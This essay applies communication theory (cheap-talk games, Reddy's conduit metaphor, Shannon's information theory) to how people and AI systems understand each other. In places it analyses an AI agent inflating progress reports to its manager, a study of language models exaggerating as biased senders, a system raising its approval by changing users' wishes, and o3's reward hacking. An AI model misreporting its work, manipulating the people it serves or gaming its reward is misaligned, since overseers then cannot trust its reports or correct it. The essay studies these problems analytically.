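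How much language can convey also depends on whether the two sides share goals, which Shannon's theory takes for granted. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not and wants the receiver to take a different action from the one the receiver would prefer. In the standard version, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message that the receiver cannot check. Sending the message does not itself affect either side's payoff. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the number, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount b, called the bias.

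Suppose an AI agent reports how complete a project is, and it gains if its manager thinks the project slightly further along than it is. If the manager believed exact figures, the agent would inflate them. A manager who knows this will not take exact figures at face value. Only broad bands such as "early", "middle" and "late" remain credible, because overstating by a whole band would push the manager's estimate higher than even the agent wants. The largest possible number of bands is

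N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. For a bias of 0.05, the expression inside the brackets is 2.7, so there are at most three bands. They run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the manager acts on the midpoint of whichever band the agent names. If the true figure is 0.47, the agent would like the manager to act on 0.52. That is halfway between the midpoints of the upper two bands, 0.30 and 0.73, so the agent gains nothing by naming the higher one. At a bias of 0.25 only one band is left, and the report tells the manager nothing.

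*Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that manage a mobile network. These agents can credibly tell one another at most log₂ N bits per message, where N is the number of bands. With three bands the limit is about 1.58 bits, and the unequal bands in the example carry about 1.40. A faster connection would not raise either figure, because the limit comes from the conflict between the agents' goals.

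Noise can even help communication. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) added a small chance that a random message replaces the one sent. In their example, a bias of 0.1 allows two bands on a perfect channel. An error rate of 1 in 126 makes three bands possible and cuts the receiver's average loss by about 3%. Because a low report might now be an error, the receiver acts on a slightly higher figure. This is closer to what the sender wants, so the sender has less reason to exaggerate. Noise has no such benefit in Shannon's theory, where the sender and receiver both want the message to arrive.

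Most requests from a person to an AI do not fit Sobel and Crawford's model. Someone who wants a train timetable has no reason to mislead an assistant whose job is to find it. The model applies when the user wants something that the AI's developer has told it to withhold. If anyone can get information about dangerous drug doses by claiming to be a nurse, the claim is weak evidence that the user is one. The model would also apply if an AI had goals of its own, since people might then distort their instructions to compensate.

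An AI's report to a person fits the model better, because the AI often knows more about what it has done, the person decides what happens next, and training may have favoured reports that win approval. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the role of the biased sender. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias instead of giving a broad band, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 82% of the information about the true number, compared with 18% in the most informative outcome that Sobel and Crawford's theory allows. The 82% excludes one model that often broke the required format.

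This openness is only partly reassuring. The researchers' decoder had learned from the models' messages how far each model exaggerated, so it could subtract the bias. A person who took the stated numbers at face value would have done exactly what the biased sender wanted. Broad bands would also have left the sender worse off, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that the experiment does not show what models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. The theory's limit applies only to claims that the receiver cannot check, so it does not cover an AI's report that its code passes every test, which a user can check by running the tests.

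## What do critics of transmission models object to, and do the objections hold for AI?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, even a sender who exaggerates starts with a definite fact to report. Communication scholars have questioned whether ordinary communication starts with anything so definite, and whether anything passes from one mind to another at all. They wrote mostly about conversation, books and television, and some of their criticisms apply to AI much better than others.

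### How a rake became a pickaxe

The linguist Michael Reddy (1979) argued in *The conduit metaphor* that English misleads its speakers about communication. They talk of "putting" ideas "into" words, "getting them across" and "finding" them in books, as if words were containers that listeners only had to unpack. Reddy estimated that about 70% of the expressions English speakers use for communication rely on this metaphor. This is weak evidence of harm, because someone who talks of getting an idea across may still know that the listener has to work to understand it. Eubanks (2001), in *Understanding metaphors for writing*, defends the metaphor as part of how people judge language ethically. Someone who calls a promise "empty", for example, is criticising the speaker, whatever theory of language the word implies.

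In Reddy's alternative, the toolmakers paradigm, people live in separate compartments of a great wheel, each with its own terrain. They never meet or exchange objects, but a machine at the hub passes sheets of paper between them. Alex, who lives among trees, designs a wooden rake and sends out the plan. Bob, who lives among rocks, starts by making a stone head. It is so heavy that he decides the tool must be for digging up rocks, so he gives it two prongs, making a pickaxe. A third neighbour makes a hoe, and a fourth makes a fishing hook. All of them received the plan intact, but they work out what Alex meant only after a laborious exchange of further drawings. Under the conduit metaphor, the hub would instead copy the rake itself into every compartment.

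On this view, partial misunderstanding is normal and people have to work to overcome it. The listener does much of this work, which Reddy calls "reconstruction and hypothesis testing" (quoted in McCarty, 2006, *problematic metaphors*). Reddy also concludes that libraries contain no ideas, only marks from which a skilled reader can rebuild some. Falk (2025), in *'content'*, recommends Reddy's essay to everyone who comments on AI and public communication.

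In *Place is the code*, Coyne (2020) quotes a passage from Reddy that describes a system much like the toolmakers' wheel. The alternatives "are not mobile, and cannot be sent", and the receiver uses the signal to repeat the sender's selection from a second copy of the list. Weaver's relay selected the King James Bible in the same way. The passage is hard to reconcile with Coyne's claim that Reddy is "highly critical of the model", or with some readers' view that he rejects Shannon's theory along with the metaphor.

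Reddy criticised the wording around the mathematics. Shannon and Weaver wrote "message" at both ends of their diagram, which suggests that the message itself travelled. Weaver also wrote of symbols that "convey" meaning and messages "heavily loaded" with it. Reddy preferred Shannon's description of the receiver as "reconstructing" the message. The toolmakers story therefore fits Shannon's theory quite well, except that Shannon assumed matching lists at both ends, while Reddy's toolmakers can't be sure that theirs match.

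### Who decides what a message means?

Reddy's toolmakers take turns as sender and receiver. In a 1994 critique, Daniel Chandler of Aberystwyth University objected that transmission models instead fix each party in one role, run in one direction, and leave out context and power. The same pictures of a football match mean different things to opposing fans, and in a doctor's surgery the doctor's account of an illness may count for more than the patient's. Chandler wrote that no serious communication theorist would still accept Shannon and Weaver's model.

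Chandler also said that these criticisms were aimed less at Shannon and Weaver than at transmission models in general, and some of them don't apply well to the original model. Shannon's theorem on corrections includes an observer who compares what was sent with what arrived. Context can also enter the mathematics through the probabilities that a decoder assigns to each message before the signal arrives. The mathematics has no comparable place for power or personal relationships. The critics have not agreed on a diagram of their own, partly because, as Chandler notes, many of them reject the idea of a formal model.

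James Carey, an American communication scholar, thought the transmission view grew out of an old wish to send messages further and faster, "for the purposes of control". He contrasted it with a ritual view, in which communication maintains the beliefs that hold a community together. People who read the same newspaper every morning may learn little from it, but it confirms a picture of the world they share with other readers.

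The cultural theorist Stuart Hall described three ways television viewers can read a broadcast. When a minister calls for lower wages in the national interest, one viewer might accept the argument. Another might accept it in general but still go on strike for better pay. A third might take "national interest" to mean the employers' interest and reject the whole argument. The third viewer has heard every word correctly, so a clearer broadcast would not produce agreement.

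Day (2000), in *The "Conduit Metaphor" and The Nature and Politics of Information Studies*, made the most political criticism. Day argues that Weaver and Wiener turned an engineering aim, delivering messages with little interference, into a standard for all language. By that standard, poetry, ambiguity and minority dialects look like noise. Day connects this standard with the Cold War, when American institutions had reasons to want clear, predictable speech.

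Day's argument is weak as a criticism of Shannon's mathematics. An efficient code gives rare messages longer signals, but it still sends them. An unusual message also isn't noise in Shannon's sense, because the source intended it. Day has a better case against people who use the theory and get to decide which differences between speakers count as errors.

### Shannon's own warning

Shannon also worried that people were stretching the theory too far. In 1953 *Fortune* compared it with relativity and quantum mechanics, although Shannon had asked the writer for "a much more modest and realistic view". *TMI*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, describes a 1955 editorial that asked radio engineers whether their information theory group should expand into management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon answered in "The Bandwagon" (1956). He expected many of the concepts to prove useful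 in other fields, but only through "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", not just by translating the words into a new domain. By this test, Cao's work on human feedback is still a hypothesis.

Part of the dispute comes from treating several theories as one. *The Code Model of Communication* argues that the model linguists use is a blend of the everyday conduit metaphor, the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's diagram of two people talking, and information theory. A good objection to the metaphor may therefore not apply to the mathematics. In *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, Mann defends the mathematics more directly and denies that Shannon ever called meaning irrelevant to communication theory. Shannon said it was irrelevant to the engineering problem.

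Genosko, in *Regaining Weaver and Shannon*, proposes reading Weaver first, and starts from Weaver's comparison of the theory to "a very proper and discreet girl" who accepts telegrams without attending to what they mean. Genosko replies that no telegraph operator ever worked like that. The young Thomas Edison read newspapers constantly to help him fill the gaps left by static and broken wires, and operators recognised friends on the line by their touch on the key. Genosko accepts that the model encouraged people to think of communication as one-way, but finds that the telegraph work that inspired it involved plenty of interpretation.

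Edison's guesswork fits Shannon's theory well. He knew which words were likely in that day's news and used the redundancy of English to restore the missing ones. A language model does something similar when it makes sense of a prompt full of typing errors. An operator's touch is harder to fit into the theory, because it told the listener something outside the set of possible messages.

### Wishes that form along the way

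Chandler observed that writers sometimes find out what they want to say only after they have written it. AI users can be in the same position. Peng's theory scores a prompt against an intent the user already has, and Shannon's equations apply to a message the source has already selected, so neither can measure anything until the user has decided what they want to say.

One reply is that people often know what they want before they type. Someone who asks an agent to delete one folder and keep another has a definite intent, and the agent can get it wrong. A wish that appears late may also depend on tastes the user already had. Suppose a user asks for a holiday "somewhere quiet", is offered a mountain cabin and a fishing village, and picks the village. If the user would have picked the village regardless of which option came first, the transmission model still works, with the user's tastes as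 the message and the two suggestions as a question that brings it out. If the choice depended on the order, there was no prior preference to recover. A developer could distinguish these cases by varying the order.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish an assistant learning what a user wants from an assistant changing what the user wants. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin to choose between two designs, and the user always comes to want the one on the screen. The design and the user's final wish then share a full bit, as they would if the assistant had correctly worked out what the user already wanted. But the assistant learned nothing about the user, and its choice determined the user's wish. The first objection therefore holds when an exchange shapes what the user wants. This also creates a problem for training, because a system rewarded for the user's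 final approval can earn that reward by changing the user's mind.

### A shared language, up to a point

Reddy's toolmakers misread one another because each interprets the plans in terms of a different environment. Abbaschian makes a similar point about Shannon's equations, which assume that the rules for encoding and decoding are known and fixed. People acquire their rules separately and in private, and two people's rules can diverge without either noticing.

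Engineers who work on "semantic communication" avoid this difficulty by design. They build systems to convey what a message is for, and judge them by how well the receiver performs a task. For example, a camera that helps a factory robot remove faulty parts can send only the fact the robot needs instead of the whole picture. The engineers can train the encoder and decoder together until the robot removes the right parts. Abbaschian points out that two people have no such design stage, but thinks the gap narrows when one party is an AI, because the AI has a designed model that engineers can inspect. So far, engineers can only partly inspect large language models.

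Shannon assumed that sender and receiver share a code, and training on human text gives a model much of that code. The model learns what people usually mean by a "brief" report, for example, which is partly why models can meet many requirements that users never state. But it lacks the part of the code that is specific to each user. If 60% of users mean one paragraph by "brief" and 40% mean one page, a model that has learned these figures exactly still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which length a new user means, and training on more text by other people will not reduce it.

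The user can reduce it by attaching an earlier report and asking for another of the same length. The user is then teaching part of the code as well as using it. Coyne draws from Reddy the lesson that people learn the code as they communicate, so the means of interpretation is part of what they pass on.

Training on preference labels only partly resembles the engineers' joint training. It fits the model to the raters, who are usually not the users. Users adapt their wording to the model, but an update can change how the model interprets a prompt that used to work. The engineers can check whether the robot removed the right part, whereas often only the user can say whether a report was brief enough. A person and an AI share a good deal of public language, so the second objection applies mainly to what is particular to one user or has changed since training.

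### When the senders disagree

Suppose a developer asks 100 raters, once each, whether a medical answer should be short or detailed, and 70 choose short. The other 30 may also prefer short answers and have chosen detailed by mistake, or they may actually want detailed answers. The labels are identical in both cases, and a majority vote selects the short answer. The vote corrects noise if the 30 chose by mistake, but otherwise it overrules 30 people whose labels were accurate, which is the kind of error Day warned about.

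The developer can separate these cases by asking each rater similar questions several times. Raters who slip at random will give varying answers, while those who want detail will keep asking for it. Information theorists have answered the objection that the mathematics allows for only one sender by extending Shannon's work to channels with several senders, and they can calculate how fast a receiver can recover all of the messages. This extension does not determine whose wishes the receiver should follow when the senders disagree. People affected by an AI's output may also have no way to send it anything. For example, a user who asks for a misleading political leaflet writes a prompt, and the developer can train the model to refuse, but the voters who would receive the leaflet have no input.

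Hall's three readings distinguish disagreement from misunderstanding. A model that refuses to write the leaflet may have decoded the request correctly. Counting the refusal as lost intent would treat a conflict between the user and the developer as a fault in transmission.

Carey's complaint about control is somewhat weaker when a person gives a machine an order, because the person wants control. It is more serious when a company's written specification shapes what a model tells millions of users. The company then influences people at a distance, much as Carey described, even if it conveys its intent to the model without loss.

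### An AI in the middle

Andrea Guzman and Seth Lewis, who study human–machine communication, argued in 2020 that their field had long treated machines as channels between people. Conversational AI does not fit that role because people exchange messages with the machine itself. The objection does not apply to most transmission accounts of alignment, which already treat the AI as the receiver. It matters more when an AI mediates between two people by writing what one of them will read.

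Abbaschian gives an imaginary example in which a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant assumes the more drastic meaning. The ministry's own AI system then treats the letter as an order when it could have been a query, and the minister reads a summary with no hedging and concludes that the matter is urgent. Nobody in the chain has an opportunity to notice the mistake. Abbaschian supports the example by citing Cemri and colleagues (2025), who list communication breakdown between agents as one of three main kinds of failure in multi-agent AI systems.

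Shannon's mathematics can represent each assistant as another noisy link, but an assistant's mistakes are often systematic rather than random. It may well misinterpret an ambiguous request the same way each time, in which case repeating the request doesn't help. Unlike a wire, though, an assistant can ask the sender what they meant.

Picca (2025), in *The Semiotic Channel Principle*, tries to bring interpretation into the mathematics. Picca regards a language model as a producer of signs that has no intentions of its own and leaves its readers to supply the meaning. The channel is an audience in a particular context. The model's messages, M, go in, and the readers' interpretations, Int, come out. Picca defines "decipherability" as the mutual information between the two:

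D = I(M;Int) = H(Int) − H(Int|M)

Suppose a model produces four equally likely messages. Readers all interpret the first message one way and the second another way. For both the third and the fourth, they split evenly between the same two other interpretations. H(Int) is then 2 bits and H(Int|M) is half a bit, so D is 1.5 bits.

Picca defines the capacity of an audience as the highest D that a developer can reach by adjusting λ, a setting that controls how varied the model's output is. Unlike Shannon's capacity, this capacity covers only the input probabilities that adjusting λ can produce, so a different model might reach a higher D with the same audience. Picca also assumes, without testing, that D rises to a single peak as the output becomes more varied.

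A high D shows that readers interpret each message consistently, but they may all be wrong. D also depends on how researchers sort the interpretations into categories, which Picca acknowledges is difficult. If the only categories are "reassuring" and "alarming", D cannot exceed one bit, however much the readers understood.

Picca's theory concerns how people interpret an AI's output, but a researcher could reverse it to study how models interpret people's prompts. Some measurements would be easier, since a model can answer the same prompt thousands of times. The researcher would still have to infer each interpretation from the model's behavior, and that behavior can be misleading, as o3's reward hacking showed.
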